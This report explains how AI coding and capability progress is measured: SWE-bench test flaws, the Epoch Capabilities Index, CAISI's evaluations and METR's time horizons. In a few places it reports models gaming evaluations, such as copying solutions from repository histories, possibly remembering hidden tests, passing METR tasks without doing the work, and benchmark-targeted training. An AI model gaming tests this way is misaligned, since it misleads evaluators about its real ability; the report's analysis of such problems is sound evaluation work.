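Some issue texts also contain the solution, because users often suggest a fix when they report a bug. *SWE-Bench+* (2024) treats this as a leak. Its review of one GPT-4 agent found 55% of the successful fixes suspicious, and removing them cut the score on SWE-bench Verified from 22.4% to 10.0%. But only 12.5% of the successful fixes were incorrect. Brand and Denain disagree that this is a leak, because suggested fixes are normal in real bug reports and many projects ask for them. They seem right if the benchmark is meant to test everyday maintenance work, though tasks that include a suggested fix are a weaker test of independent problem-solving.

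### Tests that reject correct fixes and accept wrong ones

OpenAI's 2026 statement also reports an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of the flawed tasks, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. For example, the tests for a task from the code checker Pylint load a function called "get_annotation", a name that does not appear in the issue, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another 26, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. The description of one SymPy task covers a single fault, but its tests come from a change that repaired three.

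The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3. The 82 flawed tasks are about 16% of the full set of 500, which is still more than the 5% to 10% that Brand and Denain had estimated. They read 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading systems had solved, judged 14 invalid and extrapolated.

Tests that are too lenient raise scores instead. To find them, *SWE-ABS* had an AI model write extra tests for the code surrounding each fix. It then had a model write faulty fixes that passed the existing tests, and added new tests to catch them. Of 11,041 previously successful fixes from the 30 leading systems, 2,184 (19.8%) failed the stricter tests. In one Django task, the program must convert a database password to text. The original test tried only a password that was already text, so 25 fixes without the conversion had passed.

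The leading system, TRAE, fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth. The new leader, live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro, had been 1.4 points, or seven tasks, behind. The stricter tests may contain mistakes of their own, because AI models wrote them and voted on which alternative fixes were equivalent to the human one. Some of the rejected fixes, like those for the Django password, may fail only on unusual inputs.

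An earlier study, *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), found that 29.6% of successful fixes from three tools behaved differently from the human fix on newly generated tests. A fix can differ from the human one and still be correct, so the tests exposed errors in at most 29.6% of these fixes.

### Would a maintainer accept the fix?

Even a working fix can be too long, hard to read or inconsistent with a project's conventions. In its study of SWE-bench fixes, METR asked four active maintainers from scikit-learn, the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest to review 296 AI-written fixes for 95 tasks, including 265 fixes that had passed the benchmark's tests. The reviewers did not know whether a person or a model had written a fix. As in their normal work, they either accepted the fix or requested changes, but METR told them to ignore missing tests,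 which favoured the models.

The five models in the study passed the benchmark's tests on about 56% of the tasks on average, and the maintainers would have merged fixes for about 21%. METR's adjustment for the 68% human baseline raises 21% to about 31%, which leaves a gap of 24 points. The baseline comes from only 47 human fixes, and METR does not include its uncertainty in the results. The true baseline could plausibly be between 55% and 81%, which would still leave a gap of about 18 to 30 points.

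Some fixes that passed the tests failed to solve the problem or broke other code, while others were only badly written. GPT-5 had more trouble with code quality than the Claude models. The maintainers also reviewed 31 failed fixes from 27 tasks and found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid fix. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's audit, which found faulty tests in most of the difficult tasks. Perhaps many fixes that fail a faulty test are also wrong for other reasons, but 27 tasks are too few to tell.

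METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The models had one attempt, whereas a human developer can respond to a reviewer's comments, and better instructions might have prevented many of the style problems. METR adds that the gap makes it slightly less surprising that AI tools slowed down experienced developers in its early-2025 experiment.

### The replacements

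OpenAI's statement recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI. Its public set has 731 tasks in four programming languages. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, also moved its public dashboard to SWE-bench Pro, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken and withdrew OpenAI's recommendation of the benchmark. AI agents supervised by a researcher had found 200 broken tasks, and human engineers had found 249. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, which reports an independent audit of the whole set, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company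 Artificial Analysis had by then dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' stored histories. Epoch AI prevents this on SWE-bench Verified by deleting the later history before each run.

Newer benchmarks also grade the quality of the code. FrontierCode, from the company Cognition, contains 150 tasks written by maintainers, who added quality criteria to the usual tests. Senior SWE-Bench reports a "basic" score for working solutions and a "tasteful" score that also counts design. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) gives both scores. The other scores in this table come from Anthropic's system card of June 2026.

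| Benchmark | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 80.0% | 69.2% | 58.6% |
| FrontierCode, hardest tasks | 29.3% | 13.4% | 5.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 84.3% | 82.7% | 83.4% |
| Senior SWE-Bench, tasteful | 29.1% | 25.0% | 15.9% |
| Senior SWE-Bench, basic | 46.5% | 39.8% | 56.8% |

Fable 5 leads in four of the five rows, but GPT-5.5 can come first, second or last. On Senior SWE-Bench, GPT-5.5 drops from first to last of the three when design counts, even though the tasks are the same. The Terminal-Bench differences are too small to interpret, because two organisations that ran GPT-5.5 with the same harness and settings got 81% and 83%.

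More recent comparisons agree somewhat better. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for its November 2026 model, gives no SWE-bench score. It compares five models on FrontierCode 2.0 and on FrontierSWE v2, the new edition of a benchmark of very long engineering projects. Fable 5.2 leads both, and the order of the models is the same except that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 swap second and third place. However, Anthropic chose which benchmarks to show.

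### How much of the rise was progress in programming

Little of the first jump, from 2% to 33%, can safely be credited to better models, because the new set of tasks alone doubled GPT-4o's score and the harness alone multiplied GPT-4's by ten.

The rise in 2024 and 2025 is much better evidence. METR's five models all ran in the same harness, and the number of tasks they solved increased with each release, from 30 of 95 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 63 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A straight line through these results rises by about 28 points a year, while the line for the maintainers' decisions, after adjustment, rises by about 19. On this estimate, about two-thirds of the improvement in test scores was also an improvement in code that maintainers would accept. METR calls its evidence for the slower rise weak, and leaving out GPT-5 removes most of the difference between the lines.

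The maintainers' reviews also show progress that the test score barely reflected. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only three more tasks than Claude Opus 4, but the maintainers judged its code better. The improvement, though, was mainly in repairing small, clearly described faults in well-known Python projects. Brand and Denain expected a near-perfect score to be strong evidence that models could do such work on their own, but little evidence of whether they could design new systems.

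Above about 84%, the score is hard to interpret. If OpenAI's audit is right, 418 of the 500 tasks are sound, so a model that solved only those would score 83.6%. Claude Opus 5 solved 485, so it passed at least 67 of the 82 flawed tasks. Either many of those tasks were more solvable than the engineers thought, or the model guessed or remembered what the hidden tests required.

Coding ability improved in 2026. Fable 5 scored more than twice as much as Opus 4.8 on FrontierCode's hardest tasks. It also beat GPT-5.5 by 8.6 points on CursorBench, which the maker of the coding tool Cursor builds from real requests and runs in its own product. SWE-bench Verified can no longer measure such differences. In September 2026, Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 485, 482 and 481 of its tasks under the same harness.

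## The Epoch Capabilities Index: merging many benchmarks into one scale

SWE-bench Verified has become too easy to distinguish the leading models. In 2023 the original SWE-bench was too hard, and even Claude 2 solved almost none of its tasks. A benchmark can distinguish models only while they score somewhere in the middle, and leading models now pass through that range within a year or two. A chart of progress since 2023 therefore needs several benchmarks of rising difficulty and a way to combine their scores.

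The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines benchmark results using item response theory, a method from school testing. It merges more than fifty benchmarks into one number per model, according to Globaia, a website that charts AI trends.

### A curve for each benchmark

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the score that a model should get on a benchmark as

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, which Epoch AI publishes as its ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, α is the benchmark's slope, and e is the constant 2.718... A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and the slope sets how fast the score changes around that point.

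Epoch AI's example compares WeirdML and ARC-AGI, two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to write working code for a machine learning problem, and ARC-AGI is a set of abstract puzzles.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
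| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

The bottom row follows from solving the formula for C:

C = D + ln(p / (1 − p)) / α

where p is the score as a fraction. Between 20% and 80% the logarithm rises by 2.77, and dividing 2.77 by the slope gives the number of points. The same equation puts models with no benchmark in common on one scale. A model that scores 72% on ARC-AGI and another that scores 59% on WeirdML both come out at about 150.

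Epoch AI estimates the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes together with the models' capabilities, choosing the values that best fit all the scores. The calculation doesn't use release dates, company names or computing budgets, so a rise over time can't come from an assumption that newer models are better.

Real scores scatter around the curve. Epoch AI assumes a standard deviation of

2σ_b · √(μ(1 − μ))

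where μ is the expected score and σ_b is the noise level of benchmark b. If σ_b is 0.10, the standard deviation is 10 points around an expected score of 50% but only 6 points around 90%.

A model gets an ECI only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90% after rescaling. Scores outside that range show little more than that the model is far above or below the benchmark's difficulty. On ARC-AGI, for instance, the formula gives 99.3% at ECI 169 and 99.8% at ECI 174. If a model qualifies, its scores outside the range are kept too.

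The results have no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and scores every other model relative to them, much as the Celsius scale sets the freezing and boiling points of water at 0 and 100. A model at 174 is 24 points above GPT-5, but calling it "16% better" would be meaningless, as it would be with Arena points. For each model, Epoch AI reports the average of the plausible values and a 90% credible interval, from the 5th to the 95th percentile of those values. The two anchor models have no interval because their scores are fixed.

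Old models' scores can also change when Epoch AI repeats the fit with new data. Between its May and September 2026 score tables, GPT-5.5 Pro rose from 159.4 to 161.7 and Meta's Muse Spark fell from 155.1 to 152.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro was half a point ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 in May and more than a point behind it in September. Anyone who quotes an ECI score should therefore give the date of the table, and differences of two points mean little.

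### Testing the method on past data

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the method and several tests of it. Three of the five authors worked at Epoch AI and two at Google DeepMind, which funded the work. The team collected 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covered about one-fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Some scores came from Epoch AI's own runs under consistent conditions. Others came from outside sources, usually with a different harness for each model, and those differences also affect the index.

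Ho and colleagues first checked whether one number per model could reproduce the scores that went into it. They measured the fit with R², which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for a prediction no better than guessing the average score. R² averaged 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. The index also tracks METR's time horizons (R² = 0.85) more closely than most single benchmarks do.

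The best models improved by 0.55 units a year on the scale the paper used, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.67. On that scale, GPT-5 scored 2.65 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81, a gap of 0.84 units. The two models are 20 points apart on the current ECI scale, so 0.55 units a year corresponds to about 13 ECI points a year.

To test forecasting, Ho and colleagues drew a straight line through the scores of the best models up to the start of September 2024 and extended it for a year. They chose that date to make the test hard, because OpenAI was about to release the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The line's predictions were slightly too low. The error looks larger in Epoch AI's later figures. Epoch AI's trend line for models without this kind of reasoning reaches about 138 when extended to August 2025, but GPT-5 scored 150 that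 month. At the old pace, closing that 12-point gap would have taken nearly two years.

The other test was whether a long capability series could give early warning of a sharp speed-up in progress, which some researchers expect if AI systems take over AI research. Ho and colleagues generated artificial data in which progress suddenly doubled in speed, then fitted two straight lines joined at an estimated breakpoint. With moderate noise, and with all models speeding up, the method detected the change within two to three months.

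It also raised many false alarms. On artificial data with no change at all, it reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that progress has just doubled in speed. Even if the method never misses a real doubling, an alarm raises that chance only to

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.38) = 0.23

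Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using it to prompt further investigation. On the real data, it detected a break in April 2024, when the pace rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. That is a factor of 1.95, just below the threshold of 2 they had set for an alarm.

### Fourteen points a year

Epoch AI calculated its latest trend from data as of 1 September 2026. The frontier, meaning the best score at each date, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Non-reasoning models had improved by 6 points a year. The table shows some of the models that set records.

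| Release | Model | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | Fixed |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 |
| April 2025 | o3 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150 | Fixed |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

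Benchmarks saturate quickly because the leading models now gain 14 ECI points a year. At that pace, they go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI in about eleven months, which would have taken more than two years at the old pace. The same rise in score takes about two and a half years on WeirdML, where scores increase more slowly with ECI.

The intervals are narrow compared with the trend but wider than the gaps between competing models. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol score within 1.5 points of one another, and each has an interval about 6 points wide. The index can show that all four are well ahead of GPT-5, but not which of them is best.

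Epoch AI used the September data to project a frontier score of 168 for 12 November 2026, with a 90% interval of about 164 to 174. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and two days later Epoch AI reported in its newsletter that the model had scored 174, up from the previous record of 169 set by GPT-6 Astra. If the trend had held, a score that high would have had about a 5% chance. Progress may have sped up again, but part of the difference may be due to a change in Epoch AI's method since the September projection, as a refit alone has moved scores by more than two points.

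### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Epoch AI has published several somewhat different estimates of the change of pace in 2024. Using data going back to December 2021, it estimated a rise of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 after, but warned that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. It compared this 90% acceleration with a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons, dated to October 2024. The later figures of 6 and 14 points a year come from separate trend lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, which overlap in time.

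Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve, from a single straight line to one that rises to infinity at a fixed date, to four measures of progress: the ECI, METR's time horizons on a logarithmic scale, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML. It fitted each curve to the data up to some date, used it to predict the next six months, then moved the date forward by one model and repeated the test. On the first three measures, the best predictions came from two separate straight lines, with a jump when reasoning models arrived and progress two to three times as fast afterwards. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on one growth rate.

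A single straight line best predicted scores on WeirdML, with no sign of acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML's conditions are unusual, since models get five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their training on that setup. There is also only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models. The three measures on which progress sped up mostly test programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check automatically. That suits reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts. Progress in other areas may have been steadier.

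Critics suspect that part of the acceleration comes from the benchmarks. Reasoning models arrived at about the same time as a wave of new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step problems. In Epoch AI's fit, benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones. The formula corrects for steepness if the slopes are right, but the fit also pulls the slopes towards one another to prevent extreme values. Without that pull, the newer benchmarks are about twice as steep. If that is the true figure, the index overstates recent gains by a factor of 2 / 1.5, or about 1.33, and a measured acceleration of 90% would shrink to roughly 40%.

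That calculation is rough, since slopes estimated without the pull are noisy. Adjusting the slopes also can't correct for a change in the mix of subjects. If the mix shifts towards what the newest models do well, their scores rise faster even if their other abilities don't. WeirdML fits this account too, because it is one unchanging benchmark. The agreement with METR's time horizons is weaker support than it seems, because the same critics see a similar switch between easier and harder groups of tasks there.

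The most likely explanation is still that progress in mathematics and programming sped up, because the acceleration is sizeable even after the adjustment. Its exact size is unknown, and these data can't show whether it extended to other kinds of work. Forecasters who only extend the trend from September 2024 onwards don't need to know the earlier rate of progress.

### What a point means

All statements about pace assume that one ECI point is the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. This assumption is built into the S-shaped curve, which gives a rise from 50% to 73% on any benchmark as many points as a rise from 73% to 88%. Another curve might fit the scores equally well but space the models differently, and no experiment could show which spacing is right. IQ tests have the same problem, since nobody can check whether the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145.

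Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a capability score is hard to interpret by itself and suggest comparing it with the difference between familiar models, such as GPT-4 and GPT-5. They also note that treating each benchmark as one unit can weight benchmarks arbitrarily, since splitting one into two halves of similar difficulty would double its weight without adding any information.

These choices affect the order of models much less than their spacing. The ECI has a correlation of about 0.97 with a plain ranking of the same models, so a different curve would give broadly the same picture. But a straight line on the chart is weak evidence that underlying progress is steady, because a ranking of regularly released models would also produce a fairly straight line.

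### One ability or several

The index works because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, even in unrelated subjects. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) discusses two explanations. AI companies may work on every subject before each release, for example by buying training data for each one, so that all the scores rise together without a common cause. Or the scores may reflect a general ability, like the one IQ tests are meant to measure in people. Epoch AI also suggests that gains may depend on how long a model can keep up coherent reasoning. The evidence doesn't show which explanation is right, and they lead to different forecasts. A general ability should carry over to tasks that nobody has trained for, whereas separate work on each subject would leave gaps in the subjects companies hadn't worked on.

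The correlation between benchmarks is also incomplete. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI looked for independent patterns in nearly the same data. According to Ho and colleagues, the first pattern was close to the ECI. The second was strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics, which Burnham named "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models often have this profile. Ho and colleagues' own results showed the same specialisation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, than its capability score predicted, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Someone choosing a model for programming would lose useful information by looking only at the ECI.

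Adding people to the scale causes a bigger problem. Most people solve nearly all ARC-AGI puzzles but do no better than chance on GPQA's graduate-level science questions, while many models do well on GPQA and poorly on ARC-AGI. No single number can rank people and models correctly on both tests. In 2026 an outside team therefore rebuilt the index with several human baselines, from average people to committees of experts, and four abilities: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and "legacy QA", which covers older question-answering tests. The best models scored above every human group on scientific knowledge but below the experts on fluid intelligence.

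The four-ability version predicted held-out scores far better than a single scale did, but it was less stable. Only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark had a score, so the team had to add assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, most of all on agentic capabilities. A single scale gives a steadier record of how models compare with one another, but it cannot support a claim that AI has passed human ability in general.

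### How CAISI tests for optimised scores

A developer can also train a model with the benchmarks in mind, which Epoch AI calls "benchmaxxing". An index of fifty tests is harder to inflate than a single test score, but many of the tests are public. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, runs its own tests, and some of its questions are secret.

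CAISI also controls the conditions. Every model works through agent tasks in the same simple program, a loop in which it reasons, acts and reads the result. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) defines the budget for each task in weighted tokens:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

The last weight is small because an agent keeps re-reading its earlier work. If an agent writes 200,000 tokens, reads 400,000 new ones and takes in 10 million in total, including re-reading, its weighted total is 200,000 + 92,000 + 200,000 = 492,000. That is just under the 500,000 limit for SWE-bench Verified. The limit for PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language, is one million.

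A token limit puts models that need many tokens at a disadvantage, but without one, scores depend partly on how much the tester spent. CAISI says its SWE-bench Verified scores are usually lower than other testers', probably because of its prompt, program and budget. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74% in CAISI's test in spring and 96% in Vals AI's in September, but part of the difference may come from an updated version that DeepSeek released in August.

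To combine the results, CAISI uses the Rasch model. It looks at single questions instead of whole benchmarks, and it has no slopes. A difference of 400 points on its scale means ten times the odds of solving a task. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) gave the Chinese model 800 points and GPT-5.5 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time. The scores that went into the comparison include these:

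| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (school mathematics) | 96% | 96% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 90% | 96% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 74% | 81% |
| PortBench (private) | 44% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (non-public puzzles) | 46% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32% | 71% |

DeepSeek's own report, based on benchmarks it had selected, rated the model equal to American models that were about two months old. CAISI, which chose its benchmarks before seeing any results, found the model similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The largest differences are on tests that DeepSeek had not reported, as would be expected if the model had been optimised for public benchmarks. But the widest gap is on the hacking benchmark, which CAISI also describes as public. The mathematics and science tests are nearly saturated, so they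 could hardly show a large gap even between very different models.

The ECI led to the same conclusion as CAISI. DeepSeek V4 Pro has an ECI score of 149.2, just below GPT-5's 150. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, similar to GPT-5.2 in overall ability, and their ECI scores are 152.0 and 153.3. Part of this agreement is expected because the two methods share some benchmarks. Still, it is evidence that developers have not inflated the index as much as their own announcements.

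### The distance between American and Chinese models

The best open-weight models are now mostly Chinese, so estimates of the gap between countries overlap with estimates of the gap between open and closed models. Epoch AI tracked Chinese and American models from 2023. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) used the ECI to compare open and closed models since January 2026. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported an estimate from Britain's AI Security Institute.

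| Estimate by | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models with the best American ones, average since 2023 | 7 months (between 4 and 14) |
| Edwards and Emberson | Open-weight models with the best closed ones since January 2026 | 4 months, or 8 ECI points |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with American models | About 6 months |
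| UK AI Security Institute | Leading Chinese open-weight models with closed ones | 4 to 7 months |

According to the British institute, the gap between open and closed models had been six to ten months for most of 2025. Edwards and Emberson found a slight change in the opposite direction, compared with Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate of three months.

The second row of the table looks inconsistent, because at 14 points a year a gap of 8 points corresponds to almost seven months, not four. The lag depends on how it is defined. One option is to count back to the first closed model with a higher score. In Epoch AI's table of May 2026, the open-weight Kimi K2.6, released in April, scored 151.6, a level Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. By the same method, Kimi K2.5 had a lag of nearly six months.

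Kimi K3, the next model in that series from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, appeared on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on Arena's ranking for front-end coding, the building of web pages and other visible parts of software. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counted the results that Moonshot itself had published on 35 benchmarks. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12.

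Kimi K3 scored 157.3 on the ECI, just below Claude Opus 4.8 at 157.7 and 5 points below Claude Fable 5. This was the best Chinese result so far, but American models still led. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi noted that a preliminary score lay exactly on the Chinese trend line and guessed that the model was about six months behind, because its benchmark results probably overstated its practical ability. CAISI published a preliminary comparison of Kimi K3 with the most capable American and Chinese models, but based its estimate of Kimi K3's hacking skills on a single benchmark with 41 tasks.

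The first American model to score above Kimi K3's 157.3 was GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026, so Kimi K3 was a little over four months behind. Without OpenAI's Pro versions, the first was GPT-5.5 in late April, and the lag falls below three months. The lag is very uncertain even under a single definition, because Kimi K3's 90% interval runs from 154.7 to 159.7. American models first passed the lower end seven months before Kimi K3's release and the upper end less than three months before.

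## METR's time horizons: measuring progress in hours of human work

METR's time horizon measures models in hours of human work, a more familiar unit than ECI points, which have no meaning outside their index. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing software tasks that take skilled people two hours. The two hours measure the difficulty of the task, and the model usually finishes several times faster, according to METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which lists the scores.

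METR is short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. It is a non-profit with about 30 staff in Berkeley, California, and private philanthropies supply most of its money. The major AI companies give it free computing credits but no cash, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*

### From timed engineers to a curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Sixty-six take a person at most 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. Another 97 take from one minute to 30 hours. One of these, which takes about an hour, is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another and write a program that does it. The last seven are machine learning research problems rated at eight hours each.

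METR hired professionals with about five years' experience, gave them the same instructions and tools as the AI, and asked them to work as fast as they could. Their roughly 800 attempts took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If three engineers solve a task in 40, 60 and 90 minutes and a fourth gives up after three hours, the task's length is the cube root of 40 × 60 × 90, or 60 minutes.

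Each model then attempted every task about eight times, and each attempt counted as a success or a failure. METR fits this curve to the results:

P(success) = σ(β · (ln h − ln t))

Here t is how long the task takes people, h is the model's 50% horizon, β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the S-shaped function from the Rasch model. METR bases a task's difficulty on people's working times, whereas item response theory estimates it from the models' answers.

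Suppose a model solves 77% of the 15-minute tasks, 50% of the one-hour tasks and 23% of the four-hour tasks. The curve crosses 50% at one hour, so h is 60 minutes, and a β of 0.87 reproduces the other two results. At a success rate of 80% the odds are four to one, and the logarithm of 4 is 1.39, so the 80% horizon is

60 × e^(−1.39 / 0.87) ≈ 12 minutes

The same model therefore has a one-hour horizon at a 50% success rate and a 12-minute horizon at 80%. In the 2025 paper, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% ones.

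### A doubling time that depends on the starting year

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds, and o3 reached 110 minutes in April 2025. Kwa and colleagues plotted the leading models' horizons on a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling gives a straight line, and found that the horizon had doubled every 207 days, or about seven months (95% confidence interval: 166 to 240 days). The 80% horizon had doubled at almost the same pace.

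METR trusted this pace more than any single model's score. Tasks that take humans the same time vary widely in difficulty for AI, so a sample that happened to be easy for AI would raise every model's horizon and leave the slope of the trend about the same. But o3 was already above the trend line, and METR suspected progress had sped up in 2024.

In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, some of them because models could pass without doing the work. Scores for the same models changed considerably.

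| Model | First version | Version 1.1 | 95% interval in version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | 170–729 |

Time horizon estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, so the trend line became steeper. Since 2023, the doubling time was 131 days on the new tasks and 165 on the old ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, a drawback it accepts in exchange for a better suite. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, partly because METR kept the old estimates for models from before 2023.

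The choice of starting year affects a forecast more than the change of tasks does. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, has a time horizon of 320 minutes, and about five more doublings would bring the horizon to 167 hours, or one working month.

| Trend fitted to models since | Doubling time | Horizon reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 131 days | September 2027 |
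| 2024 | 89 days | February 2027 |

The dates are 17 months apart, although all three lines use METR's data and end with the same model.

### Why forecasters adopted it

Long-term forecasts need a scale that outlasts any single benchmark. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains how human working time provides such a scale, allowing GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to appear on the same chart although no single test suited both. The ECI also combines benchmarks, but few people could say what a future score of 200 would mean, whereas a time horizon of 40 hours is a week's work for a person.

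This makes the curve easy to extend. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, projects when the horizon will reach a workday, a workweek, a workmonth and a work year of 2,000 hours. Its error bands come from resampling the models 10,000 times, so they leave out the uncertainty from METR's choice of tasks. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made a simpler calculation in January 2026. The best model then had a horizon of about five hours, and slightly less than two doublings by December would give just under 20 hours. Cotra guessed 24 hours because recent growth looked faster.

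Time horizons were also attractive because they followed a steady trend. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) takes this steadiness as a sign that the measure captures something real. The horizons' close match with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) also suggests this.

The chart soon reached people who don't read technical papers. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) cited the horizon's growth from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August 2025 to explain an early update of the International AI Safety Report. The Indian Express described AI companies trying to outdo one another's scores and investors searching the chart for signs that the boom was ending. According to Witkin's critical essay *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, called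 METR's tasks the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI.

### Running out of long tasks

METR can locate the 50% point on a model's curve only if the suite contains tasks that the model usually fails. Version 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and by early 2026 the best models were solving many of them. METR described the suite as "nearly saturated" in its progress report for February 2026.

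Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) did not take the 12-hour estimate literally but conceded that the January forecast already looked too low. With so few difficult tasks left, small decisions in the analysis also had large effects on the estimates. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, which keeps fitted values from becoming extreme. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed older models' horizons less.

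In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It did not publish time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5 at that point.

Adding longer tasks takes many hours of human work because people must do them first. Thirty new tasks of 40 hours, each timed with three successful attempts, would take 3,600 hours even if nobody failed, more than all the original timing work. In the 2025 study, about half the attempts at tasks longer than 30 seconds failed.

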